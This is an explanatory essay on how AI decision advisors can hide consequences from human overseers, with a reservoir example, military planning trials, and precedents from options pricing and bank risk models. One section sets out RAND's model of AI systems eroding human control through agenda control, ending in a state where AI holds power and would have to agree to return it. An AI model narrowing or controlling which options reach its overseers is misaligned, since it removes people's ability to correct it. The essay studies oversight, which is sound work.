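# How AI advisors affect what human overseers can foresee

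## How can an advisor limit foresight without making the decision?

An AI advisor is an AI system that predicts or describes the consequences of options while a human makes or approves the decision. Governments and armed forces use such systems for choices with more data than a person can work through in the time available. The human keeps the authority to decide, but the advisor may change the outcome range, meaning the set of possible consequences the human considers before deciding.

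In Ningbo, a city in eastern China, dispatchers decide how much water to release from the reservoirs before a storm. The city may run short of water afterwards if they release too much, and the reservoirs may have no room for the flood if they release too little. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) describes a model that runs a complete flood scenario for the local river basin in five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes with the older calculation. Every five minutes the system produces new figures for how much to release, how much to store later and how much capacity will remain at the flood peak. Dispatchers use these figures to adjust the releases.

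The US Air Force tried something similar for battle planning in a 2025 experiment called DASH 3, in which software proposed "courses of action", sequences of military moves from which a commander chooses. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the Air Force's initial results. The software needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best systems' plans were viable. People working by hand took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The United Arab Emirates decided to make a national AI system an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. The system's tasks include analyzing their decisions in real time.

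Each of these arrangements has an overseer, the person or body responsible for approving, correcting or stopping a decision or an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's job as monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight works if harms become rarer and less severe. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something has to be done, and enough control to do it. A right of veto supplies the control but not the understanding, which is the part an AI advisor affects.

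### Four places where the tool sets the outcome range

In an invented case, much simpler than Ningbo's, an official approves releases from a reservoir above a town. Her advisor simulates rainfall and water demand. For each release schedule, a screen shows the reservoir level, the river level at the town and the water left for summer. With a storm three days away, she picks a schedule that holds the river fairly high for two days, because it keeps the streets dry and the reservoir well stocked. Every forecast on the screen is accurate. But downstream of the town, an old earth embankment protects a village. A wet winter has softened it, and two days of high water might make it collapse. The simulation doesn't include the embankment's condition, and she doesn't ask about it.

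That is a blind spot, a possible consequence that the user fails to consider because the tool leaves it out. Here it comes from **the variables the tool models**. None of the official's simulations can end in a breach, because the model contains nothing that could breach. Running more simulations or using better rainfall data would not help her.

Some omission of this kind is unavoidable. In *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, Srivastava and Bunge (2026) point out that digital twins, the computer models that cities use to explore risks such as flooding, each include some things and leave others out. It matters a lot whether the overseer knows what is missing. In DASH 3 the organisers knew that their simulation did not fully cover weather, so operators added airfield closures and delays by hand. Nobody did the equivalent for the embankment. Even a well-known danger can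 be left out. A June 2026 release on the Chinese government's website lists failures of major dikes among the things the water ministry wants to prevent, but senior officials can worry about such failures while a particular dispatcher's software does not include them.

Suppose engineers now add the embankment to the model. The official's foresight still depends on **the options the tool simulates**. Say the advisor simulates three release schedules that all start when the storm arrives, and all three strain the embankment. A gentle release starting today would make room in the reservoir without pushing the river high. Nobody simulated that option, so she concludes that any release would endanger the embankment.

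AI tools are already used at this stage of real decisions. After pilots that included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) identifies scoping policy options as a use for the evidence tool built by the British charity Nesta. Such tools can also widen the choice. In DASH 2, the experiment before DASH 3, machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. But generating more options does not make up for variables missing from the model. If a model omits an embankment, none of the 6,000 release schedules it produces would account for a breach.

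The tool can also limit foresight through **the outcomes it reports**. The model might now include the embankment and the early release, but the screen still shows only its three original columns, so the official never sees the strain the computer has calculated for the embankment.

Real reservoir models have had a similar gap. Bao and Liu (2026), in *Surrogate model of flooding loss to alleviate computational burden in reservoirs operation*, explain that traditional models include the height of the downstream flood peak but not the losses the flood causes, because simulating how the water spreads takes too much computing. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate the losses in milliseconds instead of minutes, which let them account for losses when planning releases from two reservoirs in Hunan, in central China. Losses fell by 16.28% in a simulated flood of a size that comes about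 once in three years, and by 13.74% in a once-in-five-years flood. Even with perfect forecasts of the peak, the older method could still have led to the costlier releases.

The last limit is **the probability below which the tool reports nothing**. Flood services used such cut-offs before they used AI. The European Flood Awareness System sends a formal notification only if the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of exceeding the once-in-five-years flood level, according to the user guide from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. The flood must also begin between two and seven days ahead, in a catchment larger than 1,000 square kilometres. ECMWF also describes informal notifications, which start at 40%, so a 35% chance of a serious flood triggers neither kind.

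A cut-off reduces false alarms, but probability alone is a poor guide to what people can safely ignore. Suppose the official's screen has a column for embankment breaches but only reports risks with at least a 5% chance of occurring. A breach has a 3% chance and would cost $200 million, an expected loss of $6 million, so the column stays blank. The screen does list a 60% chance of $5 million in crop damage, an expected loss of $3 million. The official sees only the smaller expected loss, and she can't tell from the blank column whether the embankment is sound or the risk of a breach fell below the threshold.

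Some of the four gaps are harder to find than others. Changing a setting reveals an outcome below the threshold, and the software team can add a column or run another schedule on request. But somebody can discover a missing variable only if they know about the embankment from a source other than the tool.

### How a blind spot differs from error, bias and persuasion

Most worries about AI advice concern wrong recommendations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the algorithms in DASH 2 produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, and that some of the plans would not have worked. A general told reporters that humans would have to stay in the loop to check them. Checking is a reasonable remedy for a bad plan because the plan contains an error that a competent officer could find. The reservoir official, however, could check every number on her screen and find nothing wrong.

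Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to be wary of systems that forecast combat outcomes or a plan's chance of success, because human conflict is far harder to observe and model than the weather. This advice is sound but has a similar limit, since it would not rule out the reservoir tool, whose forecasts are good. They also ask how well users understand the scope of what a system should and should not do, which is closer to the problem here.

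A more closely related concept is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. In a review of earlier work, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) notes that decision-support software can produce this bias even when a person keeps formal authority. The official showed automation bias if she had heard about the soft embankment but dismissed the risk because the screen showed no problem. But if the three columns filled her attention and the embankment never came to mind, she may have checked everything she could think of.

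Another possibility is that she would not have thought of the embankment without the tool either. In that case, the advisor has failed to help her but has not narrowed her foresight. The word "therefore" makes the definition of a blind spot causal, and inspecting the tool cannot establish causation. Establishing it requires comparing what she thinks of when using the tool with what similar people think of without it.

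Deliberate persuasion requires a person or system with an aim. Nobody involved with the reservoir wanted the official to overlook the village. The designers may have left the embankment out because it had no sensors. The advisor would therefore pass a test of whether it lies or flatters.

Human experts also leave things out of their briefings, and the mechanism is the same, so any difference would have to be one of degree. The Ningbo platform covers 16 reservoirs together, so one omission could affect all of them, whereas 16 separate engineers would probably not all forget the same thing. Figures that change every five minutes also leave little time to wonder what is missing. Ji raises a different concern, that work on oversight concentrates on the person operating the system and neglects the people subject to the decision. The villagers know their embankment, but nothing in the arrangement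 gives anyone a reason to ask them about it.

### Agenda control and the RAND model

Political scientists have long studied a related form of influence called agenda control, which is the power to affect a decision by choosing which alternatives reach the decision-maker. For example, a committee of three must choose between plans A, B and C. One member ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the last C, A, B. In pairwise votes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A chair without a vote can therefore produce any result by choosing which two plans are voted on first, with the winner then facing the third. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C. Members can partly resist this by looking ahead, because they know all three plans exist, but they can't do so if an advisor drops plan C before the meeting.

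In a mathematical model from RAND, an American non-profit research institute, this is one of three ways that people could lose control to AI. The model, presented in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It centers on decisive coalitions. In the standard definition, a coalition is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves.

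Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A five-person board that votes by simple majority illustrates how these metrics change under each of the three pathways (the arithmetic does not come from RAND). At the start, any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each made up only of humans.

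- Human disenfranchisement means fewer humans in decision-making roles. If automation removes two of the five seats, any two of the remaining members can decide. The minimal size falls from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions from ten to three.
- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one of the ten is entirely human.
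- AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans. All five people keep their seats. For a proposal that never arrives, though, no human coalition is decisive, even if all five would have preferred it.

In the agenda-control case, the result depends on which proposals one counts. For the proposals under consideration, all ten human coalitions are intact. The loss appears only if someone also has a list of the proposals that were never presented. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle and says, "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore".

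The RAND model's main formal result is that such changes could end in a terminal state, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more alternatives and a finite group, certain reasonable-looking conditions on a voting rule can hold together only if one person, a dictator, is decisive for everything. In the RAND model, the decisive party can be a coalition instead. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) examines the logical foundations of Arrow's theorem and of later work on it.

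This shows that the end state exists, given the model's definitions, but not that any institution is moving towards it or how fast. The definition would also fit a junta of human generals, so telling whether AI systems are in charge requires the metric for membership. In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical rather than mathematical reasons why the end state might be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly.

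More basically, the model cannot account for the fact that the reservoir official would have chosen differently had she thought of the embankment, because social choice theory takes preferences as given, whatever people knew when they formed them. She is human and a decisive coalition of one, and in the original version of the example every release schedule she might have wanted was available to her, so all three metrics would show human control at its maximum. RAND's agenda control corresponds to one of the four places where a tool sets the outcome range, namely the options it simulates. One could stretch agenda control to cover her case by treating "this schedule, with a 3% chance of a breach" as an alternative that never reached her, but somebody would then have to list the consequences the tool had left out, and the lack of such a list was the original problem.

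The warning signs Boudreaux suggests have the same weakness. He would track how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. An official could take her time and reject the recommended schedule every week, but still be choosing among schedules that all threaten the village. Moon and Boudreaux also call for minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, but this official would already meet that standard.

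They also want new evaluations of how AI affects human decision-making, and RAND is developing "agency audits" to do this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) provides some groundwork by testing how far AI assistants support their users' agency, which it defines as the capacity to shape one's future by acting on one's environment. It examines the assistants' behaviour, and it recommends randomised controlled trials, which would observe the users, to find out whether models are already reducing people's agency in subtler ways.

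### Two claims to test

An invented official proves nothing about real ones. The example does suggest two claims that evidence could overturn.

The first claim is that AI advisors narrow the outcome range, meaning that people who use one consider fewer possible consequences than they would without it. Researchers can test this by giving an advisor to some participants and not others, then comparing the consequences each group lists. A few experiments have come close to that design. Researchers need to compare the contents of the lists as well as their length. Without her tool, the official might have remembered the embankment and forgotten the summer water supply, which would have left her outcome range the same size but with different consequences in it.

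The second claim is that this narrowing makes oversight worse in Gaube and colleagues' sense, meaning that harms become more frequent or more severe. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because an official who stops thinking about forty trivial outcomes may do better with the four that matter. The second claim is also much harder to test than the first, because the outcomes are often rare. If each storm carried a 3% chance of a breach, the official could approve the same schedule through 20 storms and still have a better-than-even chance of seeing no breach. Testing the claim therefore takes data from many institutions over many years. The main precedent that offers both is the use of financial models, which began well before AI advisors.

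## How did financial models change the markets they described?

A formula for pricing options is the clearest case of a financial model changing the market it described. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a given date. A put option gives the right to sell it. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a buyer pays $4 for a three-month call with a strike price of $100. If the share is at $110 when the option expires, she can buy at $100 and sell at $110, gaining $6 after the $4 she paid. If the share ends below $100, she lets the option lapse and loses her $4.

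It isn't obvious what such a right should cost. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its price, and their colleague Robert C. Merton refined the argument behind it. In its basic form, the Black-Scholes-Merton model needs five inputs: the current share price, the strike price, the time until expiry, the interest rate on riskless lending, and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. The contract states the strike price and expiry date, and anyone can look up the share price and a reasonable interest rate. Volatility is the only input nobody can observe directly, as *From constant to rough* (2023), a survey of volatility models, points out.

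Traders get around this by entering the option's market price into the formula and solving for the volatility that would produce it, called the implied volatility. With the share at $100, three months left and interest at zero, a price of $3.99 for the call above implies a volatility of 20% a year. A price of $4.98 would imply 25%.

Implied volatility can also be used to test the model. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. In the example, a call with a strike price of $110 should cost $0.95, the price that implies 20%. If it trades at $1.68, its implied volatility is 25%, and the market price is inconsistent with the model.

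The flat line depends on the assumption that share prices follow a "lognormal random walk", in which each change is independent of the one before and very large changes almost never happen. Black and Scholes also assumed that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow the whole price of a security at the riskless rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls these assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for the time. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit.

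### How Chicago's prices came to match the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened the same year the formula appeared. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and Yuval Millo wrote its history in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003). They argue that option theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it for arbitrage (trading to profit from price discrepancies), rather than because it discovered price patterns that already existed.

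Early prices did not fit the model well. Before 1973, Americans traded options on shares in a small, informal market in New York. Black and Scholes tested their formula on one New York broker's records and found that it fit only approximately, and that sellers generally got better prices than it implied. Early prices in Chicago strayed further from the model than New York prices had, as Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, later confirmed. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the Chicago opening on 26 April 1973. That day, call options traded at 30–40% above the model's figures, according to MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford in New Left Review. Gladstein telephoned Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and persuaded him that the options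 were overpriced, and he asked his firm for more money so that he could sell them.

Black then began selling traders printed sheets of theoretical option prices. New subscribers received instructions for "spreading", which meant finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buying the one with the lower implied volatility and selling the other. In the example above, a spreader would buy the $100 call, with its implied volatility of 20%, and sell the $110 call, with its 25%. Her buying raises the first price and her selling lowers the second, so the two implied volatilities move towards each other. She doesn't need to know the share's true volatility, because the sheets show her which options are mispriced relative to each other.

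MacKenzie (2006) reports in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that by the second half of the 1970s, the gap between Chicago prices and the model had shrunk until it was economically insignificant. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein ran the most thorough tests, using the exchange's own records of trades from August 1976 to August 1978. The model broadly passed, but by MacKenzie's account the test involved a good deal of judgement. Options often traded at several prices while the share price stood still. For example, with Polaroid shares apparently steady at $37.50, one type of call traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein therefore used weighted averages. He also dropped every record from the first and last 1,000 seconds of the trading day, because he considered the pricing then to be artificial. He had been an options trader and had good reasons for this, but those minutes were often among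 the busiest of the day, so the close fit he found was with a cleaned-up version of the market.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the model. The new exchange replaced private deals, often between a professional seller and an amateur buyer, with standard contracts that professionals competed to buy and sell. Competition alone could have brought prices down from their opening level. The flattening of implied volatility across strike prices is better evidence of the model's effect, because competition alone gives traders no reason to aim for a flat line, whereas spreaders were trading against the same deviations that Rubinstein later measured. But the question can't be settled, because there was no comparable exchange where traders worked without the formula.

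### Weak and strong performativity

A model is performative when using it changes the thing it describes. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I apologise". The comparison is loose, because a trader cannot make a formula true by announcing it. Models affect markets through ordinary cause and effect. MacKenzie distinguishes several levels of performativity.

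*Generic performativity* means only that people outside universities use a piece of economics, whether or not that changes anything. For example, economists celebrated the role of game theory in the American auctions of communications frequencies, but the historians Mirowski and Nik-Khah have in effect suggested that the auctions would have turned out much the same without it.

*Effective performativity* requires that using a model makes a difference. Implied volatility did so by changing what options traders thought they were trading. A single share may have dozens or hundreds of options, and the formula let traders compare them all on one scale. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm founded in 1977, a manager would open the day by telling traders whether to buy or sell volatility. Exchanges later created contracts on an index of implied volatility so that people could trade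 it directly. Trading practice had changed greatly, but this does not show whether prices had moved towards the formula.

In *Barnesian performativity*, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the world more like the theory. The main example is spreading. Another is an exemption under Regulation T for options market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options. They could hedge entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the ratio given by the Black-Scholes-Merton model. The model had assumed that traders could borrow without limit, and its use in the exemption helped one group of traders do so.

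MacKenzie does not think just any formula could have done this. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published prices half the correct ones, sellers who used those prices would have steadily lost money, and other traders would have exploited the error until everyone abandoned the formula. But a formula built into a firm's software and routines can affect prices even if the staff distrust it or have never heard of it.

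### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

An investor who fears a fall in share prices can buy put options as insurance, but these options are expensive. In 1976 the financial economist Hayne Leland of the University of California, Berkeley, realised that the Black-Scholes-Merton model offered a substitute. According to the model, a mixture of shares and cash, adjusted continuously, can produce the same returns as an option. An investor could therefore imitate a put by trading instead of buying one. Leland helped to set up a firm that sold this service, known as portfolio insurance, and many institutions bought it during the share boom of the 1980s.

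The strategy requires a fund to sell more and more of its shares as prices fall. For example, a fund might hold a share index standing at 100 and want three months of protection against a fall below 90. With volatility at 20% and interest at zero, the formula requires the fund to move about 13% of its holding from shares into cash. If the index suddenly drops to 90, the figure rises to 48%, and at 80 it is 87%.

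The strategy works for one small fund because its sales don't move the market. But the model assumes that everyone can buy and sell at the current price without affecting it. If many large funds follow the strategy, their sales lower the price, and the formula then requires all of them to sell more.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall ever, and the broader S&P 500 index fell about 20%. Portfolio insurers mostly traded S&P 500 futures, contracts to buy or sell the index at a set price on a later date, because these were quicker to trade than the shares. The futures should have moved with the index, but they fell 29%. The financial economists Jackwerth and Rubinstein put the probability of a fall that large under the lognormal random walk at 10 to the power of –160, so low that it would not be expected even once in many billions of lifetimes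 of the universe.

How much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash remains disputed. *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023) argues that indiscriminate use of the model created a feedback loop that "considerably amplified" the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford think it is hard to be certain how much portfolio insurance contributed, even in retrospect. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), a review, cites a 1998 theoretical analysis by Sircar and Papanicolaou that supports the feedback loop. In their analysis, hedging based on Black-Scholes theory feeds back into the market and raises volatility, but this does not establish how large the effect was on the day of the crash.

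The evidence from the day is also ambiguous. Heavy selling by insurers would explain the extra fall in futures, but so would a general rush to sell wherever selling was quickest. Leland recalled that his firm's futures trader warned his bosses that making all the sales the strategy required would drive prices to zero. This warning suggests that the firm may have sold less than the formula required, in which case the formula would overstate portfolio insurance's role. Many people had also expected share prices to fall, though not so fast.

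The crash had a lasting effect on option prices. Before it, *Gamma Hedging and Rough Paths* (2023) notes, implied volatility did not vary much with the strike price. Since then it has, in a pattern called the volatility skew or smile. For options on a share index, lower strike prices typically carry higher implied volatilities, so protection against a crash costs more than the model's price. In the earlier example, a three-month put with a strike price of $90 costs $0.71 at a volatility of 20%. If buyers will pay $2.02, nearly three times as much, the implied volatility is 30%. *Understanding the volatility smile of options markets through microsimulation* (2007) reports that the skew is much steeper for index options than for options on single shares, and that the index skew became much more pronounced only after October 1987.

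Traders kept the formula, but they now choose whatever volatility makes it reproduce the market price. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* describes this as a fudge. The model treats volatility as a fact about the share, but traders now use it as a convenient way to quote the price of each option. Part of the skew is a sensible correction, because large falls are more common than the lognormal assumption allows. But the skew is too large for that to explain all of it, and MacKenzie suggests seeing it as the options market's collective defence against a crash that might bring down the exchanges.

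### Three ways a model can undermine itself

If portfolio insurance did worsen the crash, using the model helped produce an event that was practically impossible according to the model, and helped end the period in which option prices fitted it. That would be counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like the model. This differs from an ordinary failure, such as a wrong weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. MacKenzie and Bamford describe three ways that using a financial model can create this mismatch between model and market.

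One is the spiral of hedging just described, which traders call a gamma trap. Delta is how much an option's price changes when the share price moves by a dollar, and it determines the size of the hedge. Gamma is the rate at which delta changes. The imaginary fund fell into the trap when its required sales rose from 13% of the holding to 48% and then 87%. The trap can also work in reverse, when a hedge forces traders to buy more and more of an asset as its price rises.

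Another mechanism is gaming, in which people look for what a model that regulates them misses. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade securities built from large packages of mortgages and other debts. Many institutional investors could buy mainly, or only, securities with good grades. The agencies published the details of their models and let the firms that built the securities download the models as software. A firm could then test different packages of debts to find the one that paid the most interest and still earned the grade it needed.

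Borrowers who pay more interest are usually riskier. If two packages of debt earn the same grade but one pays much more, the most likely explanation is that the model underweights some of its risks. Searching for the highest return at a given grade therefore tended to find the model's mistakes. MacKenzie and Bamford found that grades stayed broadly stable while the underlying debts got worse. MacKenzie also interviewed two people who had helped build systems that automated the search. Default rates on securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) were eventually about a hundred times what the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006.

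A hundredfold error could also come from a bad model, or from a fall in house prices that few people expected. MacKenzie and Bamford reply that the 2006 assumptions were defensible given experience up to then, and became false partly because firms used them to decide what to build. Quality deteriorated while grades stayed stable, which supports their argument but does not show what share of the defaults came from gaming. They also say that the causes of the crisis went far beyond gaming.

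The remaining mechanism is deliberate. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and it requires deposits, called margin, in case prices move against one of them. It came to see a danger in calculating margin from the normal distribution, the bell curve on which extreme events are very rare. If a clearing house estimates volatility from the past 100 days, and prices moved by 1% on each of them, its estimate is 1%. If a 20% fall then replaces one of those days, the estimate rises to about 2.2%. Margin requirements more than double just after traders suffer heavy losses, and traders who sell assets to raise the money push prices down further.

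The corporation switched to a Lévy distribution, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had promoted in the 1960s. A parameter called alpha determines how common extreme events are. At its maximum of 2, the distribution is normal, and lower values make extremes more frequent. The corporation estimated alpha at about 1.65. Under that assumption a crash is less surprising, so the estimates and the margin requirements change much less when one happens. The corporation hoped that assuming more frequent extremes would make the real market safer. MacKenzie came across this system during fieldwork in Chicago in 1999–2000, and it is good evidence that practitioners can anticipate a model's side effects. It is unknown whether the switch has prevented a crisis.

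### What survives the objections

In *On Performativity*, Brisset (2017) directly disputes the strong claim about Chicago, arguing that the Black-Scholes-Merton model never became self-fulfilling. Brisset considers the 1987 crash empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory underlying the model.

He is right about share prices. A market that can fall by a fifth in a day does not follow a lognormal random walk, and MacKenzie accepts this too. In MacKenzie's account, the assumptions about trading costs and borrowing became more realistic, but the assumption about share prices did not. The crash is weaker evidence about option prices. Rubinstein found that in trades from 1976 to 1978, people priced different options on the same share more or less as though a single volatility applied, and the crash of October 1987 does not change that finding. Traders can price options as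 if large jumps never happen even though shares can still jump. The model may well have changed how options were priced without changing how share prices moved. If so, the close fit between the model and option prices was no reason to think a crash unlikely.

A different objection is that performativity in its weak, "generic" sense is trivially true. Markets consist of what people do in them, so any theory people use there becomes part of the market. The same would be true of astrology if enough traders consulted it. Much of what happened in Chicago also looks like ordinary institution-building. The exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula gave options trading legitimacy and ended talk of gambling, but people who want to open a new market have always looked for respectable arguments, and without the formula they might have found others.

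A simpler explanation for the formula's success is that it was a good way to price options and traders gradually learned this. MacKenzie answers that the fit got worse again after 1987, which would be odd if traders had been converging on a permanent truth. This doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation, because the formula could have been a good guide in the 1970s and a poorer one after a crash changed what traders feared. But the two explanations are compatible. The formula had to make money for its users before it could spread widely enough to bring market prices closer to its predictions.

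The best-supported effects are therefore fairly specific. Nobody could have traded implied volatility without a formula to extract it from prices, and the exemption from Regulation T used the model's own ratio. Neither effect depends on how share prices behave. The model probably also flattened implied volatility in the 1970s, since the mechanism closely matches the measurement, but there is no control group. The case for counterperformativity in 1987 is weaker. The mechanism is sound and the skew is real, but the link between them depends on how much portfolio insurance added to the crash, which nobody has established.

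All of this evidence is about models changing markets, and we can infer little from it about what the people using them failed to foresee. Some of them foresaw a good deal. In 1976, eleven years before the crash, Merton published a paper on pricing options when share prices can jump, and Leland's trader understood what his sales would do. People can be well aware of the gaps in a model that moves prices, or overlook a danger because of a model that doesn't. Testing whether financial models also limited what people foresaw requires evidence about what bankers and regulators considered when they read a risk figure such as value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should only rarely exceed.

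## What did bank risk models leave out of their overseers' view?

After the stock market crash of October 1987, Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, wanted to know every afternoon how much his bank could lose if the next day went badly. By 1989 he had asked for a "4:15 report" that put all the bank's market risks in one place. Value at risk, or VaR, became the measure of that potential loss. It spread quickly, according to *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. JP Morgan had published its method by 1996, and regulators began to adopt VaR the following year. By the time of the speech, there were more than 200 books about it.

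A 99% one-day value at risk (VaR) of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Formally, it is the 99th percentile of the bank's one-day losses, the smallest amount that the loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. A bank can estimate it by ranking its results from the past 1,000 trading days and finding the loss that only ten days exceeded. How far the losses on those ten days exceeded that figure does not affect the estimate.

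### Losses beyond the cut-off

Suppose a position has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero. It would still be zero if the possible loss were $10 billion, so a VaR limit would not restrict how large a trader could make the position.

Another measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. This position loses $100 million in half of those cases and nothing in the other half, so its expected shortfall is $50 million. If the trader doubles the position, the expected shortfall rises to $100 million.

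An overseer who adds up VaR figures from different parts of a bank can also underestimate the total risk. Say three desks each hold one of these positions, and the three losses are independent. Each desk correctly reports a VaR of zero, so the overseer's total is zero. But the chance that at least one desk loses $100 million is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, which makes the VaR of the three positions together $100 million.

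This gap resembles the blank column on the reservoir official's screen, where a probability cut-off hid the most damaging outcome. The definition of VaR is public, though, and any director could have asked what happens in the other 1% of cases. A Swiss inquiry describes in some detail who asked such questions at one bank.

### What UBS's managers could see in 2007

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors, mainly on securities tied to American subprime mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) concludes that the bank did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

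UBS's largest source of losses was a type of security it considered almost riskless. Its traders packaged mortgage-backed securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into slices. The bottom slices take the first losses and pay the most interest. The top slice, called super senior, loses money only after the slices below it have lost all their value. Rating agencies gave it their best grade, AAA, and it paid so little interest that UBS struggled to find outside investors and kept these slices itself. It held $50 billion of them just before the crisis and wrote down about $21.7 billion.

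Managers had many figures, including VaR, stress tests and net positions, but the reporting process left out the super senior slices at more than one stage. Because the slices were rated AAA, they added almost nothing to VaR, so key internal risk reports omitted them. The reports to senior managers also showed positions only after subtracting hedges, which are trades meant to offset losses. If staff regarded a position as hedged, the reports counted it as zero, even if the hedge covered only losses up to 2–4% of the position's value. For example, a report could show zero for a $1 billion holding with a hedge that covered losses up to 3%. If the holding lost a fifth of its value, the hedge would pay $30 million and the bank would lose the other $170 million.

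No report gave senior managers a concise total of the bank's subprime positions. The data systems also lacked details about the underlying mortgages, such as the year lenders made them. A manager who suspected a problem would have had to ask someone to assemble the figures from scratch.

UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO differs from a AAA-rated government bond because it can suddenly lose its protection in a falling market. They raised this while explaining losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business that UBS had set up and then closed in May 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone pursued the point. The committee did order a "Deep Dive" into whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, UBS's research analysts were giving investors a telephone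 presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA securities to be affected.

UBS's governing bodies did not sufficiently challenge the bank's stress scenarios, and staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the trade publication Risk.net's summary of the bank's own review, senior managers in the investment bank did not demand risk assessments from the teams dealing in subprime securities. In late May 2007, the managers of the fixed-income business wrote a paper that still forecast considerable growth and called for much higher VaR limits.

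The best evidence that the models' omissions created blind spots concerns checks that UBS decided it didn't need. The bank charged its trading desks the same low rate to borrow, whatever they bought, because managers generally believed that the risk controls were sensitive enough. From 2005 they also discussed a hard limit on the size of the balance sheet, which would have counted every dollar of assets regardless of rating. They preferred other ways to slow the growth and didn't introduce a limit until mid-2007. The commission lists overconfidence in the existing controls among the bank's main failures.

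However, some competitors began to cut their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. VaR was standard in the industry, so using it did not make the danger impossible to see. The inquiry also deserves some caution as a source, because UBS's own supervisor conducted it and relied partly on the bank's account of itself. Supervisors admit in the report that they missed the danger too, and it was convenient for everyone involved to conclude that no one could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold.

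### Ten calm years of data

UBS based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to the Risk.net summary. Haldane thinks this problem was widespread. He compares what he calls the Golden Decade, from 1998 to 2007, with British records going back to the 17th century. The standard deviation of annual economic growth, a measure of how much it varies, was 0.6 percentage points in the Golden Decade but 2.7 points since 1857. For inflation, the figures were 0.9 and 5.9. A model could fit the calm decade's data very precisely and still badly underestimate how much growth and inflation could vary.

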